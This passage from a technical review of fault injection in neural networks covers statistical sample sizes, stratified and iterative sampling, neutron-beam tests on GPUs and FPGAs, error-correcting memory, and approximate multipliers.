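A margin of error of 1 percentage point is of little use if only 0.3% of faults cause a failure. For that expected rate, the formula requires just 115 injections, but the result would be compatible with any rate from zero to 1.3%, and 71% of such campaigns would produce no failures. *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the common margin of 5 points, with which an estimate of 0.16% means that the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 5.16%.

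It makes more sense to set the margin in proportion to the rate. If *e* is one tenth of *p* and *N* is large, the formula reduces to

*n* ≈ 100*t*²(1−*p*)/*p*,

which gives the 128,000 injections in the last row of the table. Multiplying by *p* shows that the campaign has to observe about 380 failures, however rare they are. The ViT-Tiny campaign observed 485, so its estimate is fairly precise. With 3,000 faults per component, as in the 2017 accelerator study, a rate of 0.3% would produce about nine.

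Campaigns on single bit positions often end without any failures. The margin formula then fails, because it gives a margin of zero for any number of injections. It is better to use the chance of seeing no failure in *n* injections, which is (1−*p*)^*n* for a failure rate *p*. At 95% confidence, an experimenter can rule out every rate for which this chance is below 5%, which leaves rates up to about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule to medical researchers whose trials detected no side effects.

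Bhaduri and colleagues flipped 115 mantissa bits in ViT-Tiny and saw no failures, so the failure rate for the mantissa as a whole could still be as high as 2.6%. They tested each mantissa bit only about five times, so the rate for any single bit could be as high as 45%. They got the number five by entering an assumed failure rate of 0.1% and a margin of error of 3 percentage points into the sample-size formula. By assuming that these bits were harmless, they ended up with a sample too small to test that assumption. They acknowledged this weakness and ran 4,600 mantissa tests on a larger network, ViT-Small. None failed, which lowers the upper limit for the mantissa as a whole to 0.07%.

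### Sampling by layer and by bit

A sample of faults that is large enough for the whole network can be far too small for its parts. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, using two CIFAR-10 classifiers small enough to test every weight-bit fault. They made each bit stick at 0 and then at 1, which gave 17 million faults for ResNet-20 and 141 million for MobileNetV2. Testing them all took 37 days for ResNet-20 and 54 days for MobileNetV2.

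For ResNet-20, the formula gives 16,625 injections for a margin of error of 1 percentage point at 99% confidence. If these are spread at random over the whole network, the first layer receives 27, but an estimate for that layer with the same margin requires 10,389. Ruospo and colleagues argue that the formula assumes every fault has the same probability of causing a failure, which is false when layers and bits differ. The estimate for the whole network is still valid, as they acknowledge, because a fault drawn at random from a mixed population causes a failure with the population's average probability. Ranking layers or bits, however, requires enough injections in each.

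Ruospo and colleagues use stratified sampling, which divides the possible faults into groups and samples each group separately. Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999) studied the technique in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, long before it was applied to neural networks. With one group for each bit position in each layer and *p* = 0.5 throughout, ResNet-20 needs 4.9 million injections, 28% of all possible faults. Ruospo and colleagues reduced this to 207,837 by guessing *p* for each bit position from how much a flip changes the stored weights on average. The average margin of error per layer was 0.08 points, compared with 1.57 for the sample drawn from the whole network.

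Bhaduri and colleagues worked in stages, using the failure rate from the whole network as the assumed *p* for each layer. The final normalization layer, which rescales the numbers just before the classification step, had the highest failure rate, at 11.11% of tests, compared with 4.29% for the worst of the twelve main blocks. The published interval for this layer, 7.4% to 14.8%, is too narrow because it treats the layer as having 384 possible faults, one per weight, when it has 12,288, one per bit. This makes the finite population correction much too strong. Using the correct number widens the interval to about 6.3% to 15.9%. A second campaign on the same layer gave 8.62%. The layer is probably the weakest, but how much weaker it is than the others is uncertain.

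The results by bit position are much clearer. Flips of bit 30, the top exponent bit, caused a failure in 449 of 514 tests and accounted for about 96% of all failures. Because bit 30 is one of 32 bits, its 87% failure rate contributes 2.7 percentage points to the overall rate of 2.93%. ViT-Small, with four times as many weights and a different set of pictures, had an overall rate of 3.18% and a bit-30 rate of 88%. The two overall rates are similar mainly because both networks store their weights in the same 32-bit format.

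### Starting small and adding more

An experimenter can also use early results to set the sample size. In the iterative method of Ruospo and colleagues (2025), the experimenter assumes *p* = 0.5 in the first round and sets a wide margin of error. The experimenter then replaces 0.5 in the formula with the observed rate and runs further rounds until the margin reaches the target. If the observed rate is close to 0 or 1, the next round uses the final target margin, since this will require few injections. If the rate is close to 0.5, the next round uses about a third of the current margin.

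In one run of the iterative method on ResNet-20, the first 670 injections gave a rate of 1.32% with a margin of 1.14 points. Another 206 brought the estimate to 1.28% and the margin to 0.98 points, under the target of 1 point. The full count gave 1.16%. The one-step method would have used 16,625 injections, but most of the reduction comes from accepting a less precise answer. The final interval runs from 0.3% to 2.26%, so its ends differ by a factor of seven. For a margin of 0.1 points, the iterative method needed about 70,000 injections on average and the one-step method needed 1.5 million.

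(The 1.16% also depends on how the group counted faults. A bit that sticks at the value it already has changes nothing, so exactly half of these faults are harmless by construction. Counted as bit flips, the rate would be 2.32%, not far from that of the vision transformers.)

The iterative method needs nearly as many injections as the one-step method when a layer has few possible faults and the target margin is very small. For a margin of 0.01 points, both methods had to inject about 99% of the 55,296 possible faults in MobileNetV2's first layer. In the last layer, which has 26 million possible faults, the iterative method injected 24% and the one-step method 86%.

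When failures are rare, the stopping rule makes low estimates more likely to become final, because a run that happens to produce few failures has a small calculated margin and stops early. If the first round produces no failures, the calculated margin is zero. At 99% confidence, a starting margin of 3 percentage points requires about 1,850 injections. If none causes a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.25%, well above a target margin of 0.1 or 0.01 points.

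### Grouping values that respond alike

TreeFI, by Bires and colleagues, needs fewer injections because it groups stored values that a bit flip affects similarly. It first records how often each value occurs in a layer. Then, for each bit position, a regression tree splits the range of values wherever the numerical effect of flipping that bit changes sharply. This produces at most about 15 intervals and doesn't require running the network on any faulty value.

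Each interval *k* has a frequency *W*, the share of the layer's values that fall in it, and a risk score *r* between 0 and 1. The score rises with the average size of the change that a flip makes, on a logarithmic scale, and serves as a guess at the failure probability. TreeFI distributes the injections so that

*n*ₖ is proportional to *W*ₖ√(*r*ₖ(1−*r*ₖ)).

TreeFI gives more injections to common intervals and to those with a score near 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to predict. It then multiplies the failure rate measured in each interval by the interval's frequency and adds up the products.

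Suppose that 90% of values lie in an interval with a score of 0.01 and 10% in one with a score of 0.5. Of 1,000 injections, 642 go to the first interval and 358 to the second. If 0.5% of the first group and 40% of the second change the prediction, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.45%. Dividing all failures by all injections would give 14.6%, because the second interval receives about 36% of the injections but contains only 10% of the values.

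Bires and colleagues checked TreeFI against a complete count of the 9.4 million possible flips in the activations of ResNet-8, using 5,000 images. Over 15 runs with different random draws, TreeFI identified the same most vulnerable bits and layers as the full count, and its average errors stayed within the target of 1 point. It used 34,934 injections and took 28 minutes, while the data-aware method of Ruospo and colleagues (2023) used 740,354 injections, took more than seven hours, and had larger errors in the most vulnerable layers. TreeFI was more accurate because it weighted the intervals by frequency. When the group applied the same weighting to the older method's results on DeiT-Tiny, another small vision transformer, its estimates matched TreeFI's.

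TreeFI needed up to 72.1 times fewer injections than the older method. On average, it needed 44.9 times fewer for activations (across five networks) and 11.2 times fewer for weights (across three). The weight figure is the fairer comparison because the older method was designed for weights, although TreeFI also has less variation to exploit in weights.

The savings depend on the risk scores being roughly right. Bires and colleagues tried 88 settings of the scoring rule on ResNet-8, and 28 of them missed the 1-point target for at least one combination of layer and bit. The setting they chose is well inside the safe region for that network. No full count exists for the larger transformers, where the savings are greatest. In the first layer of DeiT-Tiny, TreeFI used 1,042 injections, or about 33 for each of the 32 bit positions. That few injections can support a 1-point margin only if the scores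 correctly identify most values as almost always harmless or almost always harmful.

The group expects the method to work in other number formats but tested only 32-bit floating point. For fixed-point networks, *Fault Tolerance in Quantized and Pruned Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) presents a separate sampling method and reports that networks become more sensitive to faults as more of their weights are removed.

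### Finding the dangerous bits

An engineer who wants to protect individual bits needs a list of the dangerous ones, and random sampling is a poor way to get it. On average, a random sample finds the same share of the dangerous bits as it covers of all bits. Even with as many injections as there are bits, sampling with replacement finds only about 63% of the dangerous ones, because it picks some bits several times and others never.

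Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) search for these bits systematically in *BinFI*. They observed that most operations in a network are monotonic, meaning that a larger input error produces an output error at least as large. If flipping one bit of a value does no harm, flipping a lower bit in the same direction should do none either. BinFI therefore tests a bit in the middle of the value, then moves to a higher bit if the network's answer stays the same or a lower one if it changes, repeating until it finds the boundary between harmless and harmful bits. It searches separately among the bits that are 0 and those that are 1, because flipping them moves the value in opposite directions.

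For 32-bit numbers, BinFI needs about a fifth as many injections as testing every bit. It found 99.56% of the critical bits in systems for steering and for recognizing vehicles and traffic signs, while random injection with the same number of trials found about 19%. BinFI works less well with local response normalization, in which a larger input can produce a smaller output. In a version of AlexNet that uses this operation, about a quarter of the bits that BinFI marked as critical were harmless.

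Chen and colleagues themselves recommend random injection for estimating the overall failure rate. In their traffic-sign network, a random sample a quarter the size of BinFI's came within 0.2 points on average.

*ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) also looks for harmful faults, but it samples them at random with unequal probabilities. It calculates how strongly each weight, activation and bit influences the output and selects the influential ones more often. Up to 60% of its first hundred or so faults were critical, as much as 15 times the share under uniform sampling. The 60% cannot serve as a failure rate because the sampling favors influential faults. To estimate the rate from such a sample, an experimenter would have to weight each result by the inverse of its selection probability, much as TreeFI corrects for its uneven sampling.

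### Faults, pictures and trained copies

Repeating a campaign from scratch could change the result because the new sample contained other faults, the test used other pictures, or training produced different weights. The standard formula covers only the first of these, and it assumes that every fault is equally likely to be selected. Bhaduri and colleagues first picked one of the network's weight arrays at random, with equal chances for large and small arrays, and then picked a weight within it. A network of this design has about 150 arrays. Two of them are in the final normalization layer, so this layer would receive over 1% of the injections although it holds 0.007% of the weights. The 2.93% is therefore an average over arrays. Its margin of error does not include the difference between this average and an average over bits, or the difference between random single flips and the faults of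 a real chip.

The precision of an estimated failure rate also depends on how many pictures are tested. BinFI's full counts and the Ranger tests used only ten pictures per network. If the failure rate varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average over ten random pictures has a standard error of 5/√10, or about 1.6 points, and more injections on the same pictures do not reduce it. Ruospo and colleagues ran each fault on all 10,000 test images, which makes this error small. For activation faults, TreeFI chooses a picture and a location together, so differences between pictures contribute to the variation among its 15 runs.

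Bhaduri and colleagues tested every fault in ViT-Small on the same 128 images. They argue that this is enough because over 92% of failures were catastrophic, and a collapsed network does badly on any 128 images. The argument is convincing for collapses but does not extend to small losses in accuracy, since a single changed prediction among 128 moves the accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

Training usually starts from random values, so two trained copies of the same design have different weights and possibly different weak points. The vision-transformer study tested one trained copy of each network, and the 15 TreeFI runs repeated the injections on the same copy of ResNet-8. An engineer installing one particular weight file can ignore this variation. For a claim about a network design in general, each trained copy counts as one observation, however many faults are injected into it.

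## Software injection checked against a neutron beam

With enough injections, an experimenter can measure precisely how often a single bit flip changes a network's answer. That rate applies to a real chip only if particles cause errors similar to single bit flips. Experimenters can test this by running the network on a processor in a neutron beam and comparing the errors with injected ones. Cosmic rays produce neutrons in the atmosphere, some of which reach the ground and disturb transistors, and a beam speeds up the same process.

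*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* checks software injection against a neutron beam for graphics processors (GPUs), which run many neural networks. It extends beam results that Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues first presented in *Characterizing Deep Neural Networks Neutrons-Induced Error Model* (2022). The group ran three trained networks on an Nvidia K40. One was the classifier ResNet, and the other two were YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN, object detectors that locate and label each object in a picture. They ran a newer detector, YOLOv3, on an Nvidia V100.

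The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with 13 per hour at sea level. The group reports a ratio of about eight orders of magnitude, but these figures give nearly nine. At that ratio, an hour in the beam delivers as many neutrons as about 110,000 years at sea level.

Dividing the number of errors by the number of neutrons per square centimetre gives the chip's sensitivity, and multiplying this by the natural flux gives its failure rate. If 100 errors occur while 10^11 neutrons cross each square centimetre, the sensitivity is 10^−9 cm². At a natural flux of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, the chip would fail 13 times in a billion hours, or 13 FIT. This scaling works only if each error comes from a single particle, so the group kept the rate below one error per 1,000 runs. They published only relative rates to protect business-sensitive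 information, so readers cannot compare these GPUs with the 10 FIT that the road-vehicle standard allows.

Each network ran for at least 24 hours, not counting recovery from crashes. A monitoring program restarted the network when it hung, and a remote switch cut the power when the host computer stopped responding. Crashes and hangs were more common than silent corruption in every configuration. The group attributes the crashes and hangs to frequent hand-overs between the GPU and its host. A test that corrupts only weights and activations therefore misses these more common failures.

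### How one particle corrupts a row or a block

Between 70% and 86% of the operations in these networks belong to matrix multiplications. In a matrix product, each output is the sum of one row of the first matrix multiplied, number by number, with one column of the second:

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50).

If a flip turns the 2 in the first matrix into 10 before the multiplication starts, the top row of the result becomes 1×5 + 10×7 = 75 and 1×6 + 10×8 = 86, while the bottom row stays correct. The whole top row is wrong because every output in it uses the corrupted input. A wrong number in the second matrix would corrupt a column, and a flip in a finished output would corrupt only that output.

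A GPU divides a large matrix product into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to one of its processor blocks, where threads work in groups of 32 called warps. If a particle upsets the circuit that schedules the threads, some of them may run in the wrong place or fall out of step, which corrupts much of the tile. When the researchers ran plain matrix products in the beam, most corrupted results had more than one wrong element, in a line, a rectangle or a scattered pattern. Each of these results came from a single strike whose effect spread during the computation.

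### What error-correcting memory removes

The group calls a silent corruption tolerable if the output numbers change but the classification or the detected objects stay the same. It is critical if the class changes, or if a detector misses an object or adds one that isn't there. For a classifier, critical corruption is the same as SDC-1.

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores check bits alongside the data. In these GPUs, it corrects one wrong bit in a word and stops the program if it detects two. The group could switch ECC off only on the K40, where the beam was narrow enough to miss the external memory. The following table scales the number of silent corruptions for each network so that the value without ECC is 100.

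| Network on the K40 | ECC off: tolerable / critical | ECC on: tolerable / critical |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | 92 / 8 | 8 / 13 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95 / 5 | 10 / 3 |
| ResNet | 92 / 8 | 18 / 4 |

The shares of critical errors for ResNet come from slides by Rech, a member of the group. The totals with ECC on follow the conference paper, in which Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues report that 21%, 13.6% and 22% of the silent corruptions remained. The longer paper gives the same percentages as reductions. This must be a mistake, because it would mean that ECC multiplied YOLOv1's critical errors by six.

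ECC removed 80% to 91% of the tolerable errors. It protects registers and caches, where a flip usually causes one wrong output or one wrong line, which a network often tolerates. It doesn't cover the arithmetic units or the schedulers, where faults produce blocks of wrong outputs. Critical errors still fell by about a third in Faster R-CNN and by more than half in ResNet, so the group's conclusion that ECC is ineffective against them is too strong for those two networks. The rise in critical errors for YOLOv1 is hard to explain and may be due to small counts. ECC also raised the crash rate by up to 30%, because it halts the program whenever it detects a double flip.

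### Matching the beam in software

To reproduce the beam errors, the group modified NVBitFI, a tool that changes the results of machine instructions on a real GPU. They injected four kinds of fault:

- **Single flip:** one bit changes in the result of one instruction.
- **Random value:** a random number replaces the result of one instruction.
- **Random values across a warp:** random numbers replace a result in all 32 threads.
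- **Zeros across a warp:** zeros replace a result in all 32 threads.

The warp-wide faults come from earlier circuit simulations, in which one fault in a shared part of a GPU corrupted every thread in a warp. In plain matrix products, single flips always produced exactly one wrong element. Errors under the beam usually did not follow this pattern. Warp-wide faults produced rectangles of wrong elements in at least 95% of cases when the GPU multiplied with ordinary instructions instead of its special matrix units.

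For YOLOv3, the group compared the share of critical errors. The entries marked "about" follow from the ratios they published.

| Source of the errors | Critical share, 16-bit | Critical share, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron beam | 21% | 27% |
| Mix of all four injected faults | about 24% | about 27% |
| Single flips only | about 7% | about 3% |
| Random values only | 26.9% | 39.0% |
| Random values across a warp only | 45.7% | 50.1% |

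With 16-bit numbers, the mix's share of critical errors was 3.53 times that of single flips, and with 32-bit numbers it was 8.66 times. Single flips clearly understate the harm here, and the matrix products support this. The exact factors are less certain because, with 32-bit numbers, only about 58 of the 2,000 single flips (2.9%) had any visible effect, and at most some of those were critical errors.

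The close match between the mix and the beam is weaker evidence than it looks. The group injected each kind of fault equally often, without measuring how often particles cause each kind. Since the separate shares run from 3% to 50%, some mixture of them would match any beam result in that range. The injections also used only video frames that had already produced critical errors in the beam. Faults in these frames are probably more likely than average to cause critical errors, which would raise all the injected shares.

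YOLOv3 is a detector, which has more ways to fail than a classifier because missing one pedestrian among several objects already counts as critical. ResNet, the only classifier in the study, was tested in the beam but not with injection, so it is still unclear how much single bit flips understate the harm to a classifier on a GPU.

### Vulnerability factors

Engineers call the probability that a fault has a visible effect a vulnerability factor. Its value depends on where the fault begins.

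- **Architectural vulnerability factor (AVF):** the fault is a flip in any bit of a hardware structure, including bits that hold nothing useful at the time.
- **Software vulnerability factor (SVF):** the fault is a wrong result from one executed instruction.
- **Program vulnerability factor (PVF):** the fault is already in a value that the program can see, so only masking within the software counts.

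Suppose that 60% of wrong instruction results change the output of program A, which uses 5% of the chip's registers, and 20% change the output of program B, which uses 50%. A has the higher SVF, at 60% against 20%. But particles hit registers at random, and most registers are unused while A runs. If flips in used registers change the output at the same rates as wrong instruction results, the AVF of the registers is 0.60 × 0.05 = 3% for A and 0.20 × 0.50 = 10% for B, so B is the more vulnerable program by this measure.

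Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *GPU Reliability Assessment*, found such reversals in 23 of 55 pairs (42%) of general GPU programs. They measured the AVF on a simulated GPU and the SVF with NVBitFI on a real one of nearly the same design. With 3,000 injections per experiment, some of the programs may have been too close to rank reliably. They also protected the programs by running every computation three times and taking a majority vote. This eliminated silent corruption in the software injection tests, but some still occurred on the simulated hardware. A flip can corrupt a finished output in a cache after the program last reads it, and the wrong value then goes to memory without another check.

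### Simulating only the part that is hit

Circuit-level simulation removes the need to guess what pattern of errors a flip will cause, but the beam group cites an estimate that it would take 480,000 hours, or about 55 years, for one configuration of a matrix product on a GPU. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work for systolic arrays, which are grids of MAC units that pass numbers to their neighbours at every clock cycle.

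1. The network runs as ordinary software up to the chosen layer.
2. The tool takes one small block of that layer's matrix product and passes it to a circuit simulation of the grid alone, without the rest of the chip.
3. It flips a bit in one register of the grid during one clock cycle.
4. It puts the block's result back into the layer's output, and the software completes the run.

For the first layer of ResNet-50 on an 8-by-8 grid, simulating the whole chip took 76 minutes, while simulating only the grid took 5.86 seconds. Across five grid sizes, simulating only the grid was 569 times faster on average. Full campaigns took only 6% longer on average than injection in software. The outputs were identical to those of HDFIT, a slower tool that adds injection code to every signal in the circuit. This match confirms that the faster method reproduces a circuit simulation, but not that the simulation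 behaves like a physical chip.

The group tested ten pretrained classifiers with 8-bit numbers and nearly 42 million faults. On average, 0.55% of faults in the grid changed the predicted class, compared with 2.98% of software-injected faults, so software injection overstated the harm about fivefold here. Much of the gap comes from two vision transformers, in which around 9% to 10% of software-injected faults changed the class, compared with 0.9% of faults in the grid. For the other eight networks, the average ratio of the software rate to the grid rate is just under three.

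A number corrupted in software affects every multiplication that uses it. A flip in a register of the grid affects only the multiplications the number has not yet reached, and some of those multiply it by zero, which masks the error. Software injection leaves out this hardware masking.

The beam study pointed the other way, but it measured how many silent corruptions were critical, whereas ENFOR-SA measures how many flips change the answer. The simulated grid also lacks the memories and the main controller, and in a GPU the schedulers were a source of the worst errors. The grid does have simple control signals. If a flip wrongly switches on the one that moves finished sums down, it corrupts the struck unit and every unit below it, so the upper rows are the most critical. An injector that changes only weights and activations cannot flip these signals.

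### Which protection looks best

Engineers often use injection to choose between protection methods, and for that only the ranking of the methods matters. Esposito and colleagues tested whether the ranking stays the same when errors are injected at two different levels. At the instruction level, they made single bits stick at 0 or 1 in a GPU's registers and arithmetic units and counted how often each stuck bit changed a value. They then flipped bits in the network's weights or neuron outputs at comparable rates.

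The three protections, Ranger, Swap ReLU6 and Adaptive Clipper, all limit activations. Swap ReLU6 replaces ReLU with a version that never exceeds 6. Adaptive Clipper adjusts the weights as well as limiting activations, so the network is no longer frozen. The table shows the remaining accuracy at an error rate of about one bit in 100,000.

| Protection | MobileNetV2: weights / arithmetic units | ResNet-18: weights / arithmetic units |
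|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% / 34.3% | 30.7% / 67.3% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 72.5% / 49.1% | 41.3% / 50.4% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 81.6% / 60.6% | 30.6% / 71.7% |
| Ranger | 69.4% / 68.5% | 43.9% / 42.5% |

For MobileNetV2, Swap ReLU6 works better against bit flips in the weights, while Ranger works better against stuck bits in the arithmetic units. For ResNet-18, Ranger ranks first against weight flips but last against stuck bits, where it does worse than no protection.

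However, the disagreement is less complete than Esposito and colleagues suggest. When they flipped bits in neuron outputs instead of weights, Ranger ranked first for both networks, and it also ranked first for stuck arithmetic bits at a tenth of the error rate. The choice of target and error rate can therefore change the ranking as much as the choice of level. Separately, Swap ReLU6 lowers ResNet-18's fault-free accuracy from 88.1% to 72.8%.

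### Flips outside the weights

A program that runs a network also contains instructions, settings and the names of layers, and a particle can corrupt those too. Gongye and Fei (2024), in *One Flip Away from Chaos*, tested such errors on a commercial accelerator, the AMD-Xilinx DPU. The DPU runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. They took the compiled file of a small network for handwritten digits, flipped each of its roughly 47,000 bits in turn, and ran every version on the real device.

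They describe about 25% of the flips as severe, but their detailed figures add up to 21.3%. The program failed in 8.7% of cases, the whole system locked up in 8.1%, and accuracy fell by more than a fifth in 4.5%. Only 0.33% of flips were severe in the section that holds the weights and biases, compared with 22% to 35% in the sections with the instructions, so a test that flipped only weights would have made this network look almost immune.

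Some of the dangerous bits belonged to scale factors, which convert each layer's large sums back into 8-bit integers. Flipping the top bit of the factor 134 turns it into 6, and most of the layer's outputs then become the largest or smallest possible value. Gongye and Fei repeated this in software on an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. In more than half of the layers, flipping the top bit of the scale factor reduced accuracy to chance.

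The 21.3% figure probably does not apply to large networks. Weights made up about a tenth of this 5.8-kilobyte file, but they probably take up most of ResNet-50's file, since that network has about 25 million of them. A second test with a 10.1-kilobyte file gave a similar overall share, but that network was also tiny.

A particle can also change an FPGA's circuit by flipping a bit in the configuration memory, which stores the wiring plan. The change lasts until someone reloads the plan. In *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025) flipped configuration bits in a DPU running 14 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, and separately used software to flip bits in the same networks' weights. They counted a fault as strong if it changed the predicted class for more than 10% of the images.

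They conclude that software tests underestimate the impact of faults. This holds only among faults that had some effect, where 47% of those in the hardware and 25% of those in the weights had a strong one. Among all faults, strong effects were more common for weight flips (25.22%) than for hardware faults (6.61%), because the hardware masked 86.07% of its faults. The comparison is also uneven, because the software networks used 32-bit floating-point numbers and the DPU used 8-bit integers. The 25% is far above the 2% to 3% that other campaigns found for single flips in 32-bit weights, so something in the software test may be unusual.

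Beam tests can also reveal faults that injection tests leave out. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes a spiking network, whose neurons exchange brief pulses, running on an FPGA in a neutron beam. Accuracy stayed stable in runs of about 20 minutes but dropped abruptly in two of the six runs that lasted about four hours. The injection simulations had covered only bit flips in the memory that stores the connection strengths, and the drops may come from faults elsewhere. Unlike a frozen classifier, the network was still learning during the long runs, and a single upset may have led it to learn something wrong.

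### What software injection is good for

In a beam test, experimenters see only the chip's output. If YOLOv3 misses a pedestrian, they cannot tell which part of the chip the neutron struck or which layer amplified the error. With software injection, they can identify the layer, because they know where the fault began and can inspect every layer after it. They can also repeat the same fault on another picture or with a protection switched on, which they cannot do in a beam because they cannot aim neutrons at a particular transistor.

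Software injection also takes less time. Yang and colleagues needed 10 machine-days for their software measurements and 1,258 for the simulated hardware. Buccellato and colleagues needed 2.8 seconds per injection in software and 10.5 on the board, where reloading the circuit took most of the time. At those speeds, if failures are so rare that an estimate needs a hundred thousand injections, the injections would take about three days in software and twelve on the board.

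The two methods can be combined. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates* (2020) first runs small test programs in a beam, each repeating one type of instruction, and records how often particle strikes corrupt the result. These rates have statistical uncertainty but don't depend on assumptions about the circuit. An experimenter could use them to weight each kind of injected fault by how often it actually occurs, a step missing from the YOLOv3 mix.

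## Approximate multipliers in an unretrained network

An approximate multiplier can get nearly every product slightly wrong, whereas a particle strike rarely corrupts a calculation. But the multiplier's errors are predictable, so an engineer can choose a circuit that suits the network or compensate for the errors before the network runs.

### Leaving out part of the multiplication

A binary multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. To multiply 5 by 3, or 101 by 011 in binary, it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds up the results in columns, which gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. Without the circuitry for the two rightmost columns, the 1 and the 2 are missing and the answer is 12.

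An 8-bit multiplier forms 64 of these one-digit products. Removing the eight rightmost columns eliminates 36 of them, along with the adders that sum them. Meng, Burleson and De Micheli (2025) calculate in *Gradient Estimation Methods of Approximate Multipliers for High-Accuracy Retraining* that this lowers the multiplier's power by 60% in a 7-nanometre process. But 98% of the multiplier's results are then too small, by up to 1,793, where the largest correct result is 65,025.

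Other designs come from an automatic search. In *Using Libraries of Approximate Circuits in Design of Hardware Accelerators*, Mrazek, Sekanina and Vasicek (2020) extend EvoApprox, a public library of approximate circuits. Their program starts from an exact multiplier and makes small random changes to its gates and wires. It keeps a changed circuit that is smaller and whose error stays within a set range, and it repeats the process a million times. The extended library contains 29,911 approximate 8-bit multipliers.

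### Four measures of error

An 8-bit multiplier has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a program can test them all. If *M*(*a*, *w*) is the approximate product of an input *a* and a weight *w*, the error is *M*(*a*, *w*) − *aw*. Four measures summarize the errors over all pairs:

- **Error probability:** the share of pairs with a wrong product.
- **Mean error distance:** the average size of the error, ignoring its sign.
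- **Worst-case error:** the size of the largest error.
- **Bias:** the average error with its sign, so that positive and negative errors cancel.

Suppose one multiplier makes errors of 0, −4, 0 and +4 on four input pairs, and another makes errors of 0, −4, 0 and −4. Both have an error probability of 50%, a mean error distance of 2 and a worst-case error of 4, but the first has a bias of 0 and the second a bias of −2.

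### Why bias matters in a long sum

A neuron adds up many products. If the errors in these products are independent, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the error in the sum of *k* products has mean *kμ* and standard deviation √*k* × *σ*. The standard deviation grows more slowly than the mean because positive and negative deviations partly cancel.

Zervakis, Frustaci and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Highly Approximated Multipliers in DNN Inference*, report the average error and spread of an 8-bit multiplier without its six rightmost columns. Its products are too small by 80 on average, with a standard deviation of 52. A neuron that looks at a 3-by-3 patch in 64 feature maps adds up 576 products. Its sum will be too small by 576 × 80 = 46,080, give or take √576 × 52 ≈ 1,250. With the same spread but no bias, the typical error would be only the 1,250. (Neighbouring pixels often have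 similar values, so real errors may be less independent than the formula assumes.)

An error of 80 can matter even when products are in the tens of thousands, because many quantized networks store a weight of zero as a number in the middle of the range, such as 128, to make room for negative weights. With an input of 100, an exact multiplier computes 12,800, and the chip later subtracts 12,800 to get the correct contribution of zero. If the multiplier is off by 80, the full error remains after the subtraction.

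In the library study, Mrazek and colleagues put one type of multiplier at a time into all convolutional layers of trained ResNets and measured the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 without retraining. The table shows a few of the results, with mean and worst-case errors as percentages of the output range. The last row is for a broken-array multiplier, which omits a block of adder cells.

| Multiplier | Power | Error probability | Mean error distance | Worst-case error | ResNet-8 accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
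|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82.85% | 89.35% |
| NGR | 70.6% | 96.4% | 0.065% | 0.25% | 81.02% | 88.39% |
| PKY | 65.0% | 64.7% | 0.25% | 2.79% | 68.94% | 88.21% |
| DM1 | 49.9% | 98.2% | 0.20% | 0.89% | 62.13% | 84.04% |
| 12N4 | 36.3% | 87.3% | 0.43% | 2.15% | 19.30% | 15.56% |
| Broken-array | 66.2% | 94.3% | 0.20% | 0.78% | 16.34% | 24.78% |

DM1 and the broken-array multiplier are nearly equal on the first three measures, but ResNet-50 reaches 84% with DM1 and only 25% with the broken-array multiplier. The difference is probably due to bias. The broken-array multiplier never gives a product that is too large, so its errors add up instead of cancelling, whereas nothing in the evolutionary search forces DM1's errors in one direction. This explanation is an inference, because the study does not report DM1's bias.

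### Correcting the sum

An engineer can cancel a known bias without retraining by adjusting the stored constant that each neuron already adds to its sum. In the example above, raising this constant by 46,080 would be enough. Armeniakos, Zervakis and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, describe a method of this kind that allowed 1.4 times the energy saving for an accuracy loss of 0.5%. Once the bias is gone, only the spread of the errors remains. Armeniakos and colleagues cite an experiment with 600 multipliers that also found the variance and the root mean square of the error to be the best predictors of a network's accuracy.

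Zervakis and colleagues reduce the spread as well, by estimating the error while the network runs. One of their multipliers ignores the lowest bits of the input, so each product is too small by the weight times the ignored remainder. If the weights are 10, 12 and 14 and the remainders are 1, 3 and 2, the sum is too small by 10 + 36 + 28 = 74. The chip adds up the remainders, multiplies the total by the average weight, and adds the result, 6 × 12 = 72, to the sum. The correction needs only one extra multiplication per sum, and it works well because the weights in a filter tend to be close together.

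With two ignored bits, the average accuracy loss of six unretrained networks on CIFAR-10 fell from 4.00 to 0.28 percentage points, and the array of MAC units used about 35% less power. With three ignored bits, the loss fell from 25.16 to 4.12 points, and the array used about 45% less power. The same designs lost more accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and where the loss with two ignored bits fell from 9.57 to 1.43 points.

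### ALWANN: a multiplier for each layer

Layers differ in how much error they tolerate, so a chip could save energy by using less accurate multipliers in some layers than in others. In ALWANN, Mrazek and colleagues tested this with the 36 multipliers then in EvoApprox. They trained three ResNets on CIFAR-10, froze them and converted them to 8 bits. The largest, ResNet-50, has 49 convolutional layers and performs 120 million multiplications per image. It is much smaller than the ImageNet network of the same name.

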